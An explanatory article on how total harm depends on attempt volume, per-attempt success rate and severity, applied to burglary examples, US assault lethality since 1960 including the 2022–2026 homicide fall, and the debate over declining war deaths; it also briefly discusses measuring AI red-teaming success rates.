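# Success rates per attempt and total harm when the number of attempts changes

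## How a rate, the number of attempts and total harm are related

A success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. In crime, war, computer security and AI safety, the attempts are attempts to do harm, and people often judge a defence by how low it keeps this rate or by how many attempts it stops. The rate describes a single attempt, but the harm that a city or a company's customers suffer over a year also depends on the number of attempts and the damage each success does. Total harm can therefore rise while the success rate falls, and vice versa. One short formula covers cases ranging from homicide statistics to AI systems.

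### The formula for total harm

An attempt is one try at causing harm, or one occasion on which harm could occur: an assault, a launched drone, a ransomware attack (criminals lock up a victim's files and demand money), a request to an AI model. The volume, N, is the number of attempts in a stated period. The success rate, p, is the share of attempts that cause the harm in question. The severity, s, is the average harm that one successful attempt does, in deaths, dollars or whatever unit fits. Total harm over the period is

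H = N × p × s

For a past period, the number of attempts times the success rate times severity equals the total harm that occurred, provided the counts are right. This follows from the definitions, since the success rate is successes divided by attempts and severity is harm divided by successes.

Forecasts are less reliable. Terrorism analysts use nearly the same formula, with the probability of an attack in place of N. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, which reviews more than 60 articles and reports, found that the field mostly defines risk by threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that multiplying these factors ignores correlations among them. In a hypothetical example, half of all years have 100 attempts with a 10% success rate, and the other half have 1,000 attempts with a 30% success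 rate. The average is 155 successes a year, but multiplying the average number of attempts (550) by the average rate (20%) gives only 110.

Defenders often publish a catch rate instead, which is the share of attempts stopped by interception, detection or refusal. The pass-through rate is one minus the catch rate. It can be higher than the success rate because an attempt that nobody stops can still fail, as when a drone gets past every gun and lands in a field. But if a constant fraction of unstopped attempts do harm, the success rate is proportional to the pass-through rate, and the arithmetic below works for either.

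### Changes multiply

Divide one year's harm by another's and the formula becomes a product of three ratios:

H₂/H₁ = (N₂/N₁) × (p₂/p₁) × (s₂/s₁)

In an invented city, burglars make 10,000 attempts a year, 30% of them succeed, and each successful burglary costs the household $2,000, so total harm is $6 million. The city then subsidises better locks. The success rate falls to 24%, but attempts rise to 15,000. The number of attempts has changed by a factor of 1.5 and the success rate by 0.8, while the loss per successful burglary has stayed the same. Total harm has therefore risen by a factor of 1.2, to $7.2 million, even though a smaller share of attempts succeed.

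Suppose that, from the same starting point, attempts drop to 6,000 and the success rate rises to 40%. Attempts are multiplied by 0.6 and the success rate by 1.33, so total harm falls to $4.8 million even though each attempted burglary is more likely to succeed. If severity also rises that year, to an average loss of $2,500, total harm returns to $6 million.

### Break-even growth

How much growth in volume does it take to cancel an improvement? If a rate falls by a fraction d, then 1 − d of it is left. Harm stays where it was when volume grows by a fraction g such that (1 + g)(1 − d) = 1, which gives

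g = d / (1 − d)

This g is the break-even growth. It is always larger than d, and for big improvements it is much larger.

| Fall in the rate | Growth in volume that cancels it |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% (twice the attempts) |
| 90% | 900% (ten times the attempts) |
| 99% | 9,900% (a hundred times the attempts) |

If the average harm per success stays the same, a defence that cuts the success rate by 99% reduces total harm until the number of attempts has grown 100-fold. After a cut of 10 or 20%, growth of about 11 or 25% is enough to bring total harm back to its earlier level, which may happen within months in a field where attempts get cheaper every year.

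If the number of attempts grows at a steady pace, total harm eventually returns to its old level after the success rate is cut. When attempts double every year, this takes one year if the rate is halved and about three years and four months if it is cut to a tenth, because a tenfold increase in attempts takes about 3.3 doublings.

### Catch rates close to 100%

When a catch rate falls from 98% to 96%, the share of attempts that get through doubles, from 20 to 40 in every thousand. The same two-point fall from 50% to 48% raises that share by only 4%, from 500 to 520 in every thousand. Harm depends on the attempts that get through, and a given fall in the catch rate increases their share by a larger proportion when the rate is closer to 100%.

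It is safer to convert catch rates into pass-through rates before comparing them, and to calculate break-even growth from the pass-through rates. Raising the catch rate from 98% to 99% halves the pass-through rate, from 2% to 1%, so attempts would have to double to cancel the improvement.

### The probability of at least one success

Total harm is the natural sum when harms add up, as burglary losses do. Sometimes a single success is already the disaster, for instance one nuclear warhead on a city. Then the quantity that matters is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

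P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance of at least one success is 4.9% in 5 attempts, 39.5% in 50 and 99.3% in 500. For N attempts, this chance is close to N × p while N × p is well below 1, then levels off towards 100%. The probability can also differ between attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each request to a language model (an AI system that produces text in reply to text) its own probability of a bad answer. They multiply the probabilities of a good answer together and subtract the product from 1 to get the chance of at least one bad answer.

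Whether a missile defence's success rate is good enough depends on how many warheads it faces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (2016) gives the chance that at least one of n warheads gets through as 1 − pⁿ, where p is now the probability of destroying each warhead. Against 20 warheads, the chance that none gets through is 67% if p is 98%, and 44% if p is 96%. Wilkening's *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999) considers a defence whose goal is an even chance that no warhead lands on an allied city during an entire war, against arsenals of 50 to 200 missiles. By the formula, meeting that goal requires a p of 98.6% against 50 missiles and about 99.65% against 200.

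### What independence assumes

Attempts are independent when the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of another. Fifty attempts at 1% each produce half a success on average whether or not they are independent, so average total harm is the same either way. But the probability of at least one success depends on how the attempts are linked. Suppose all 50 rely on the same flaw in a lock, and there is a 1% chance that the flaw exists. If it exists, all 50 attempts succeed, and if it doesn't, they all fail. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1%, compared with 39.5% if the attempts were independent. Someone who knows only that each attempt has a 1% chance of success can conclude only that the probability of at least one success is between 1% and 50%.

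Estimates of total harm often go wrong when attempts are repeated on the same targets. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the formula for independent tries at one task, then show that the average success rate over many tasks can rise far more slowly because some tasks are much harder than others. In an extreme case, suppose each try has a 2% chance of success on half of all targets and no chance on the other half, so the average is 1% per try. After 50 tries at every target, 32% of targets would have had a success, whereas the simple formula predicts 39.5% from the 1% average. After 500 tries, the share would be 50% rather than the predicted 99.3%, and more tries would not raise it.

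Failures can also be linked in missile defence. If four interceptors each hit 80% of the time and their misses were independent, all four would miss only 0.16% of the time. But if the radar fails to track the warhead, all four miss, which Wilkening calls a common mode failure. With a 95% chance of tracking the warhead, the chance of intercepting it is 0.95 × 0.9984, or 94.8%, and a fifth interceptor would raise that only to 95.0%.

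Success rates can also mislead when studies count different things. In AI red teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave, the usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests or runs that obtain the forbidden result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these figures are actually the share of goals that testers reached, and that studies allow different numbers of tries per goal. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Two studies of the same request to the same system can therefore report rates of 1% and 98% without either making an arithmetic error.

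### What a test without failures can show

If testers see no failures in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.1%. At a failure rate of p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 5% when p is almost exactly 3/3,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. For n trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

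An upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate allows up to 1,000 expected failures in a million attempts. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a million attempts would take about three million trials with no failures. Jones and colleagues note that a typical evaluation set for language models contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. They argue that a test can miss failures because of this difference alone, even if its queries come from exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

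The figure of 1,000 is an upper bound, not a forecast. If the true rate is 0.01%, 3,000 attempts will all succeed 74% of the time, and a million attempts will produce about 100 failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in further calculations, and recommends working with the whole range of plausible rates. Drug regulators have encountered this problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody has observed.

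The bound can also be too low, because it assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to check how thorough the detection was when a study reports no adverse effects, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. If testers notice only half of all failures, 3,000 trials with no observed failures give the same bound as 1,500 trials with perfect detection, so the bound doubles to 0.2%.

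### Why volume and rate do not move separately

In the burglary example, N and p changed independently, but they are usually connected for at least three reasons: the mix of attempts changes, attackers respond to defences, and failed attempts often go unrecorded.

The mix of attempts is the share of the volume that each kind of attempt makes up, where each kind has its own success rate. Here is an invented example with skilled and amateur burglars.

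| | Attempts, year 1 | Success rate, year 1 | Attempts, year 2 | Success rate, year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled | 500 | 40% | 600 | 44% |
| Amateur | 500 | 5% | 2,400 | 6% |
| All | 1,000 | 22.5% | 3,000 | 13.6% |

Both groups became more successful, but the overall success rate fell by two fifths because many more amateurs attempted burglaries. The number of successful burglaries rose from 225 to 408. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that it occurs because an overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, and the weights can differ between the two sides of a comparison.

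The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* sets out demographers' standard remedy, which is to split the change in the overall rate into a part due to the mix of groups and a part due to the rates within each group. The overall rate above fell by 8.9 points. If each part is valued at the average of the two years, the change in mix lowered the overall rate by just under 11 points and the changes in group rates raised it by about 2. An official who saw only the overall fall would credit the locks, when the fall came entirely from the larger share of amateurs.

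Attacker response is a change in how often, when or how attackers strike because of the defence. In the simplest case, an attacker keeps trying until he has a certain number of successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, he needs 1/p attempts per success on average, so halving p doubles the number of attempts he makes. This is exactly the break-even increase in volume, so total harm doesn't change. The attacker's costs go up, but that may not matter to him if attempts are nearly free.

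The way attackers respond can also help the defender, even when it raises the success rate. Suppose the city in the table does something in year 2 that deters all the amateurs but none of the skilled burglars. The success rate rises from 13.6% to 44%, while successful burglaries fall from 408 to 264.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows that an attacker's knowledge can change the success rate even when the defences stay the same. In the paper's example, an attacker can strike once, using either plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance.

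- If he can learn nothing more, he picks B and succeeds 60% of the time.
- If he can find out beforehand whether B would work, he uses B when it would and falls back on A when it wouldn't. His success rate is 60% + 40% × 30% = 72%.
- If he can investigate both plans, he strikes only when one of them is going to work. That happens 72% of the time, and his success rate is 100%.

Brown and Cox say the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker has full knowledge of both plans, because only then is an attack less than certain. That seems wrong if the defender cares about successes. By their own figures, an attacker who can investigate both plans succeeds as often as one who can investigate only B, and more often than one who knows nothing. Similarly, an attacker who waits for good odds will make few attempts and have a high success rate, which reflects his patience as well as the quality of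 the defence.

Failed attempts often go unrecorded, which distorts the success rate. A burglar who tries a door and walks away, for example, often leaves nothing to report. *Missing data as data* illustrates the general problem of silence with burglary counts. If 99% of residents respond and none has been burgled, that is decent evidence that burglary is rare, but if only 10% respond, it is not. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the police hear of every success but only 300 of the 900 failures. The recorded success rate is 100 out of 400, or 25%, when the true rate is 10%. If a campaign got residents to report the other 600 failures, the recorded rate would fall to 10% and the recorded number of attempts would rise by 150%, but the total harm would be the same.

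The product N × p is 100 both before and after the campaign, so counting successes avoids this error, unlike using the rate. Catch rates also tend to overstate how well defences work, because attempts that get through unnoticed are missing from the total.

### When a rate is the right measure

A rate is the right measure for comparing two defences against the same attempts. Volume, mix and severity are then equal for both, so the ratio of total harm equals the ratio of the rates (H_A/H_B = p_A/p_B). An engineer choosing between two spam filters can run both on the same 10,000 messages and see which is better without estimating next year's spam. Randomly assigning each message to one of the filters also works if the sample is large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article shows that a Simpson reversal cannot occur when the two sides of a comparison have the same mix.

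Even when the attempts match, two rates are comparable only if the errors in counting successes also match. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two AI systems that both actually fail half the time. An automated judge of whether attacks succeeded is 80% accurate on each, but its errors are mostly missed failures on one system and mostly false alarms on the other. The measured rates are 46% and 60% on average. Comparing the spam filters therefore requires hand-checking a sample of each filter's verdicts. How much spam reaches users next year still depends on how much the spammers send.

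## Assaults and homicides in the United States since 1960

The number of homicides in a year equals the number of serious assaults multiplied by the share that end in death, which criminologists call lethality. In the formula for total harm, assaults are the attempts, lethality is the success rate, and the severity of each success is one death. If ambulances get faster and surgeons get better, more victims survive, and the police record their cases as assaults instead of homicides. The number of homicides can then stay level even as serious assaults increase.

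Harris, Thomas and colleagues (2002), in *Murder & Medicine*, argued that assaults in the United States rose enormously between 1960 and 1999, while better medical care made each assault much less likely to kill. Critics accept that medicine improved but doubt the assault figures.

### Lethality in police records

Harris and colleagues used the FBI's national compilation of police records. An aggravated assault in these records is an attack with a deadly weapon, or one that causes or threatens serious injury. The researchers treated a homicide as an aggravated assault that ended in the victim's death, so that

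lethality = homicides / (homicides + aggravated assaults)

| | 1960 | 1999 | 1999 as a multiple of 1960 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homicides | 9,110 | 15,522 | 1.70 |
| Aggravated assaults | 154,320 | 911,740 | 5.91 |
| Both together | 163,430 | 927,262 | 5.67 |
| Lethality | 5.57% | 1.67% | 0.30 |

The lethality of assaults fell by 70%, or about 3% a year. By the break-even formula, this would offset a 3.3-fold increase in assaults. Recorded assaults grew by much more than that, so homicides still rose by 70%. Because the population also grew, the homicide rate rose only slightly, from 5.1 to 5.7 per 100,000 people.

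The share of assaults that kill is easy to confuse with the total number of deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *Upgrades in Emergency Care Cut Assault Deaths, Study Finds* reported that deaths from criminal assaults had dropped almost 70%, but counts a few lines later showed that they had risen by 70%. Only the share of assaults that killed had dropped.

To test whether medicine contributed to the fall in lethality, Harris and colleagues compared counties with and without hospitals, trauma centres (hospital units for severe injuries) and regional trauma systems. They found that this kind of care was strongly linked to lower lethality, and concluded that changes in weapons and other factors had at best a modest influence on the trend. The county comparison is decent evidence that trauma care saves assault victims, but much weaker evidence about how much of the 40-year national decline it produced.

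"Murder and Medicine" estimated that without the medical progress since 1960, the country would have had 45,000 to 70,000 homicides a year instead of 15,000 to 20,000. The simplest version of the calculation applies the 1960 lethality to the assaults and homicides of a later year. It gives about 51,700 deaths for 1999 and about 64,700 for 1993, when recorded assaults peaked.

Hoffman's blog essay *Have Americans Become Less Violent Since 1980?* attributes a higher range, 50,000 to 115,000 homicides, to the same study. Even in 1993, 115,000 homicides would have required a lethality of 9.9%, far above the 1960 figure. Medical care at its 1960 level could not have led to that many homicides unless attacks had also become more dangerous.

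### How police recording changes the ratio

All of these estimates assume that the police counted the same kinds of events in 1999 as in 1960. If the police recorded a larger share of non-fatal assaults over time, measured lethality would fall, just as the recorded burglary success rate fell when residents reported more failed attempts. Suppose that 50 people a year die from assaults in a city, and the police go from recording 950 non-fatal aggravated assaults a year to recording 1,950, although the actual number stays the same. Measured lethality drops from 5% to 2.5%. An analyst who applied the old 5% to the new total of 2,000 would expect 100 deaths and would wrongly credit medicine with saving 50 lives a year.

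Eckberg (2014), in *Trends in Conflict*, collects evidence that American police changed their recording in this way. Several criminologists attribute much of the recorded rise in aggravated assaults to 911 call centres, computerised data entry, the women's movement and laws requiring arrests for domestic violence. One of them, Jencks, estimated that the share of reported assaults that police recorded almost doubled between 1973 and 1988.

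Lethality in police records fell from 4.46% in 1973 to 2.22% in 1988. A doubling in the share of assaults that police recorded would explain nearly all of this fall. If they had recorded half as many aggravated assaults in 1988, lethality would have been 4.35%. This assumes that Jencks's estimate for assaults in general also holds for aggravated ones, which may not be quite right, since police had always been more likely to record serious assaults than minor ones.

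### Serious injuries in the victimization survey

For his own test, Eckberg used the National Crime Victimization Survey instead of police records of assaults. Since 1973, the survey has asked a large sample of households about crimes they have suffered, including any injuries, whether or not they told the police. Eckberg counted these as serious injuries: gunshot and stab wounds, broken bones, lost teeth, internal injuries, being knocked unconscious, and any other injury that put the victim in hospital for at least two days. He then divided homicides by homicides plus serious injuries, leaving out victims under 12 because the survey does not cover them.

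| | 1973 | 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggravated assaults recorded by police | 420,650 | 911,740 |
| Lethality based on those assaults | 4.46% | 1.67% |
| Serious injuries estimated from the survey | 299,919 | 234,232 |
| Lethality based on those injuries | 5.91% | 5.91% |

Recorded assaults more than doubled while serious injuries fell by 22%. On the injury measure, lethality did not fall at all.

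At least one of the two series must be badly wrong, and Eckberg calculates the size of the error in each case. If lethality was flat, about 579,000 of the 911,740 assaults recorded in 1999 were incidents that police would not have counted in 1973, and recording would have had to expand by almost 4% a year. If lethality fell as much as it did in police records, there were about 648,000 serious injuries in 1999, of which the survey counted only 234,000, and the share it detected would have had to shrink by almost 4% a year.

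The first assumption is easier to believe. Jencks's estimate implies that recording grew by up to 4.7% a year until 1988. There is no comparable evidence of a change in the survey, since 96% of contacted households still cooperated in 1993, about the same as in the 1970s, and cooperation declined only after that.

But the survey has serious problems. It leaves out homeless people and people in institutions, and young Black men, who face a high risk of violence, are especially likely not to respond. Eckberg notes that if the survey's estimate of gunshot injuries for 2007 to 2011 were correct, 56% of gunshot victims would have died. In hospital data, the figure was about 18%, so the survey must be missing most people who are shot and survive. Harris and colleagues had left the survey out partly because of such gaps. A constant undercount would make lethality look too high without creating a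 false trend, but nobody can be sure that the undercount stayed constant.

The survey estimates are also subject to sampling error. Based on Eckberg's standard errors for 1973 and 1999 alone, they are compatible with a fall in lethality of about a quarter, but not with the 62% fall in police records over the same years. The survey cannot be used to check changes before 1973, by which time police-recorded lethality had already fallen by a fifth from its 1960 level.

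Hoffman defends the original finding by looking only at guns. He uses figures from Harris and colleagues, in which the share of gun assaults ending in death fell from 15.5% in 1964 to 5.4% in 1999. The FBI counts every assault with a gun as aggravated, so officers cannot reclassify these cases by judging them more or less serious. This is probably the best argument for a real decline in lethality. But police can still record more incidents in which someone only waves a gun, and these make up much of the total. Eckberg cites hospital-based estimates that about 20% of people shot in assaults died in the 1990s, so a lethality of 5.4% means that most recorded gun assaults wounded nobody.

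The 45,000 to 70,000 estimate therefore looks much too high as a measure of medicine's effect, because it attributes the whole change in the ratio to medicine even though police were expanding the count of assaults in the denominator. These data are not enough to determine how much smaller the true number is.

### Better medicine without lower lethality

It seems odd that lethality stayed flat when trauma care improved so much. Hoffman cites hospital studies in which the death rate from abdominal gunshot wounds fell from 30% around 1960 to 9.5% around 1995. The studies cover particular hospitals, but they compare the same type of wound and don't depend on how police record assaults.

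Eckberg answers in part that better care can help only people who would otherwise have died and whom doctors could have saved. When San Diego set up a regional trauma system, preventable trauma deaths fell by about 92% between 1979 and 1986. But reviewers had judged only 11.4% of the earlier deaths preventable, so total trauma deaths fell by about 10%. Among Americans killed with guns in 1992 to 1995, 58% died before receiving any medical care. Emergency departments also became more crowded in the 1990s, and many closed.

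The other part is a change in the mix of injuries. Between 2001 and 2010, assaults killed 20.2% of people with gunshot wounds, 1.65% of those with cuts or stab wounds and 0.15% of those injured in other ways. Gunshot wounds made up about 3.5% of these injuries. If that share had been one percentage point higher, overall lethality would have been about a fifth higher, at 1.16% instead of 0.97%, even if each type of wound had stayed equally lethal. The share of homicides committed with guns rose from 60% in 1985 to 72% in 1994. Eckberg concludes that medicine reduced deaths but that changes in weapons and strained hospitals offset the gain.

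### Most assaults are not attempts to kill

Lethality measures how often assaults end in death. It is a poor measure of how often people who try to kill succeed because, when used as a success rate, it counts every assault the victim survives as a failed killing, even a robbery in which the robber only shows a knife. Between 1992 and 1998, 71% of aggravated assaults in the victimization survey caused no injury, 16% caused minor injuries and 12% caused serious ones. Lethality can also fall simply because threats make up a larger share of recorded assaults.

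In *Homicide and medical science*, Andresen argues that the index used by Harris and colleagues probably includes too many assaults that were never potential homicides. He tests this on Canada, which had similar medical technology and a fairly steady share of homicides by gun or knife. If medicine had driven the American decline in lethality, Canadian lethality should have fallen too. According to Eckberg's summary, it did fall when Andresen used the same kind of broad assault figures, but when he used narrower categories such as attempted homicide, it showed no reduction after 1980.

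Attempted homicides are a better count of attempts to kill, but officers have to judge the attacker's intention before recording one, and their standards may also drift. Andresen also questions whether homicides and assaults followed different trends, because their growth rates were highly correlated. This argument is weaker, because two series can rise and fall together while one grows faster. Eckberg points out that aggravated assaults consistently grew faster than homicides in Andresen's own table.

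Changes in attackers' intent can also raise lethality. If more attackers aim at the head, a larger share of assaults end in death, even if the number of assaults and the quality of care stay the same. The ratio of wounded to killed in war is hard to interpret for similar reasons.

### The rise in lethality after 1999

The police and survey measures of lethality both rose after 1999. Average lethality in 2000 to 2010 was 9.8% above its 1999 level in police records and 14.7% above it in Eckberg's survey-based injury measure, although the second difference is within sampling error.

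Estimates of the later increase in lethality differ widely. *Trends in the Lethality of Crime* (Berg and Rogers, 2025), a research brief for the Council on Criminal Justice, divided homicides by the assaults reported in the victimization survey. This ratio rose from 2.0 homicides per 1,000 assaults in 1994 to 7.2 in 2020, a 3.6-fold increase. Lethality calculated from police records rose by only about 16% between the same two years. Berg and Rogers's denominator includes minor assaults and verbal threats, and surveyed assaults of all kinds fell by 80% over the period. A large drop in minor fights would raise their ratio even if serious attacks were no deadlier.

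Some of their annual changes are hard to believe. Estimated deaths per 1,000 gun assaults tripled between 2014 and 2015, from 69.5 to 207.1, probably because the survey reaches few victims of gun crime, which makes the estimate unstable. The brief also reports that assault lethality rose by 95% in 2020, but the changes it gives for that year, a 29.6% rise in the homicide rate and a 24.5% fall in the assault rate, imply a rise of about 72%.

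Berg and Rogers suggest that more people carrying guns, larger magazines and more powerful ammunition made violence deadlier. Some medical evidence is consistent with this. The University of Washington's *More U.S. gunshot victims dying before reaching a hospital* describes a study that found a growing share of deaths occurred before hospital care and linked this to more powerful weapons. In King County, Washington, the fatal share of gun injuries among adolescents rose from about 19% in 2011 to 32% in 2021, according to the rates in *Adolescent firearm injury trends at a Level I trauma center*, though those figures cover injuries of every intent, not just assaults. In Baton Rouge, by contrast, *Annual Homicide Rate as a Proxy for Overall Gun-Related Violent Crime* found that gun violence grew faster than homicide between 2014 and 2020, so the homicide count alone would have underestimated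 the increase.

Changes in recording may have pushed the police ratio up after the 1990s. Hoffman describes pressure on New York precinct commanders to report lower crime figures, which gave them a reason to classify borderline felony assaults as misdemeanours. Recorded felony assaults there fell by 42% between 2000 and 2009, and misdemeanour assaults by 9%. Removing minor cases from the denominator raises the ratio even if assaults have not become deadlier.

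The Council on Criminal Justice's *Less Frequent, More Deadly* (2025) reports an even more abrupt change in Chicago. Recorded gun robberies rose by nearly 500% from 2019 to 2020, starting in January, while total robberies fell by 2%. The Council concluded that the police had probably changed how they recorded weapons, so it left robberies out when calculating Chicago's gun lethality. Including them would have made the city's gun violence appear suddenly much less lethal.

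### The fall in homicides since 2022

The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 murder rate at 4.1 per 100,000 people, tied with 1955 and 1956 for the lowest since national estimates began in 1936. Its published rates also show how lethal recorded assaults were.

| | Murders per 100,000 people | Aggravated assaults per 100,000 people | Lethality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
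| 2014 | 4.4 | 229.3 | 1.9% |
| 2019 | 5.0 | 241.5 | 2.0% |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 271.3 | 2.4% |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 272.6 | 2.4% |
| 2025 | 4.1 | 238.0 | 1.7% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the murder rate fell by 38%. Assaults, including fatal ones, fell by 13%, and the share of them that ended in death (lethality) fell by 28%, so lower lethality accounts for most of the improvement. Lethality is now about where it was in 1999, the lowest point in Eckberg's series.

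Lethality continued to fall in the first half of 2026. The Major Cities Chiefs Association's *Violent Crime Survey* (2026) has preliminary counts from 66 American police agencies, which recorded 2,162 homicides and 110,768 aggravated assaults, down from 2,611 and 117,416 a year earlier. Their combined lethality fell from 2.2% to 1.9%. *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (Lopez and Boxerman, 2026) reports a 23% fall in lethality across 17 cities, using a measure that adds robberies to the denominator. On that measure, lethality was 45% below its peak in the first half of 2021.

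A shift away from guns is more likely to explain this than better trauma care, which can hardly have improved enough in three or four years. In Lopez and Boxerman's data, gun assaults fell by 45% between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2026 in the nine cities that reported them, while all aggravated assaults fell by 15% in 21 cities. The shift explains less of the most recent fall in homicides, which dropped by 18% in the year to the first half of 2026, while gun assaults dropped by only 6%. Lopez and Boxerman say there is no single or easy explanation for the low homicide rates.

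## Battle deaths and the claim that war is declining

Better military medicine can reduce battle deaths even if the number of casualties (everyone killed or wounded in battle) stays the same, much as better trauma care can reduce homicides.

Several scholars argue that war is in decline, citing mainly a fall in battle deaths. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal objected in 2014 that better medicine makes the decline look larger than it is. By her estimate, counting the wounded reduces the fall since 1946 from about 50% to less than 20%. How much her objection matters depends on which measure of war these scholars claim has declined.

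### Deaths, deaths per head and numbers of wars

The best-known defenders of the decline are the psychologist Steven Pinker and the international relations scholar Joshua Goldstein. In a 2011 newspaper article, which Ceasefire.ca's *War on the decline?* summarises, they argued that wars had become both rarer and less deadly. These are separate claims, and the second depends on the unit. Mogensen (2021), in *Is War Declining?*, shows how much the unit matters for the Second World War:

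- By total battle deaths, it is the worst war in history.
- By deaths as a share of the warring countries' populations, it ranks below the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, the Chaco War of the 1930s and the Iran–Iraq War.
- By deaths as a share of world population, Pinker ranks it only ninth among history's violent events.

The evidence for a decline is strongest for battle deaths per person. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) found that this risk fell substantially after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. The evidence is weaker for the number of wars. The course text *Is War Less Deadly?* finds the late 20th and early 21st centuries about as warlike as the historical average.

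Deaths per head measure how dangerous war is to the average person, but they are a poor guide to whether governments have become more peaceful. Mogensen cites the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's point that armies don't grow as fast as populations, so the share of people who die in battle can fall even if states fight as readily as before.

### Fazal's argument

*Dead Wrong?* (Fazal, 2014) starts from four changes that made soldiers more likely to survive. Fazal describes them in *The Reports of War's Demise Have Been Somewhat Exaggerated* and in the Global Observatory's *Is War in Decline?* (2014).

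1. Vaccination, better childhood nutrition and field sanitation mean that soldiers are healthier when they are hit.
2. Anaesthetics and antibiotics made surgery safer, and the return of the tourniquet reduced deaths from blood loss, the leading cause of preventable battle deaths.
3. Wounded soldiers once lay on the field for days or weeks. Helicopters now take them to hospital, and NATO usually keeps its troops within an hour's flight of one.
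4. Helmets and body armour protect the head and trunk, where wounds are most likely to kill.

Fazal measures the result with the wounded-to-killed ratio. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Nonfatal Casualties and the Changing Costs of War*, puts the ratio at about 3:1 historically and between 10:1 and 17:1 for recent American forces. The change is smaller across all the armies in her data, where, according to Mogensen, the ratio rose from less than 2:1 in 1750 to more than 6:1 today.

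With r wounded for each person killed, lethality is 1/(1 + r).

| Wounded per death | Lethality | Casualties in a war with 1,000 deaths | Deaths in a war with 4,000 casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 25% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 14% | 7,000 | 571 |
| 10 | 9% | 11,000 | 364 |
| 17 | 6% | 18,000 | 222 |

A war with 1,000 deaths has 4,000 casualties if three people are wounded for every death, and 11,000 if ten are. A historian who compares the two wars by deaths alone would treat them as equally large, even though the amounts of fighting were very different.

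### Fixed death thresholds

The ratio also affects how many wars are counted, because researchers define wars by the number of deaths. The Correlates of War project adopted a threshold of 1,000 battle-related deaths to separate wars from lesser conflicts. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) includes conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Both thresholds stay the same over time.

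A war with 4,000 casualties just reaches the 1,000-death threshold if three people are wounded for each one killed. If ten are wounded for each one killed, the same war causes about 364 deaths and isn't counted. A war today therefore needs more casualties to meet the threshold than a 19th-century war did, and Fazal concludes that the datasets probably leave out several recent conflicts.

The number of wars left out depends on how common wars just below the threshold are. Mogensen's impression is that researchers on both sides accept that war sizes follow a power law, which means that multiplying the threshold by a given factor always removes the same share of wars. If, for illustration, quadrupling the threshold removed half of them, lowering it from 1,000 deaths to 364 would increase the number of wars counted by about 66%. That is a large correction, but it assumes that every army's ratio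 rose from 3:1 to 10:1.

Defenders of the claim that war is declining note that conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths have become rarer and smaller ones more common. Better survival could also explain part of this pattern, since some of the smaller conflicts might have reached 1,000 deaths with older medicine.

A rough remedy is to use a lower threshold for recent wars. *A deeper look at interstate war data* describes a list of wars between states since 1816 with at least 500 battle deaths. With seven wounded per death, 500 deaths correspond to 4,000 casualties, the same as 1,000 deaths with three wounded per death. Even a threshold based on casualties would leave out dangerous confrontations in which hardly anyone is hurt. The University of Alabama's *do not select on fatal conflicts* gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example, and the university's researchers have named more than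 235 confrontations without any deaths.

### How much of the decline is left

In a passage that Mogensen quotes from her 2014 article, Fazal writes that even with the wounded included, "the number of casualties of war still fell," and she does not claim that war has increased. In her brief, she adds that a fall of less than 20% is probably too small to establish a trend.

Her two percentages imply a modest change in survival. If deaths fell by 50% and casualties by 20%, the number of casualties per death rose by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Starting from 3:1, that means a new ratio of 5.4:1, far below the American figures. A rise to 7:1 would have cancelled the halving of deaths completely, and a rise to 10:1 everywhere would have meant 38% more casualties than in 1946. (This treats both percentages as changes in total deaths and casualties. The brief speaks of the "incidence" of armed conflict,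 which could also mean the number of conflicts.)

The fall in deaths per head is much harder to offset with a higher ratio of wounded to killed. World population roughly tripled between 1946 and 2014, so a halving of total deaths cut deaths per head to about a sixth. To cancel that, casualties per death would have had to rise sixfold. The ratio of wounded to killed would then have gone from 3:1 to 23:1, which is above even the highest American figure. If total casualties fell by 20%, as Fazal's figure has it, casualties per head still fell by more than 70%.

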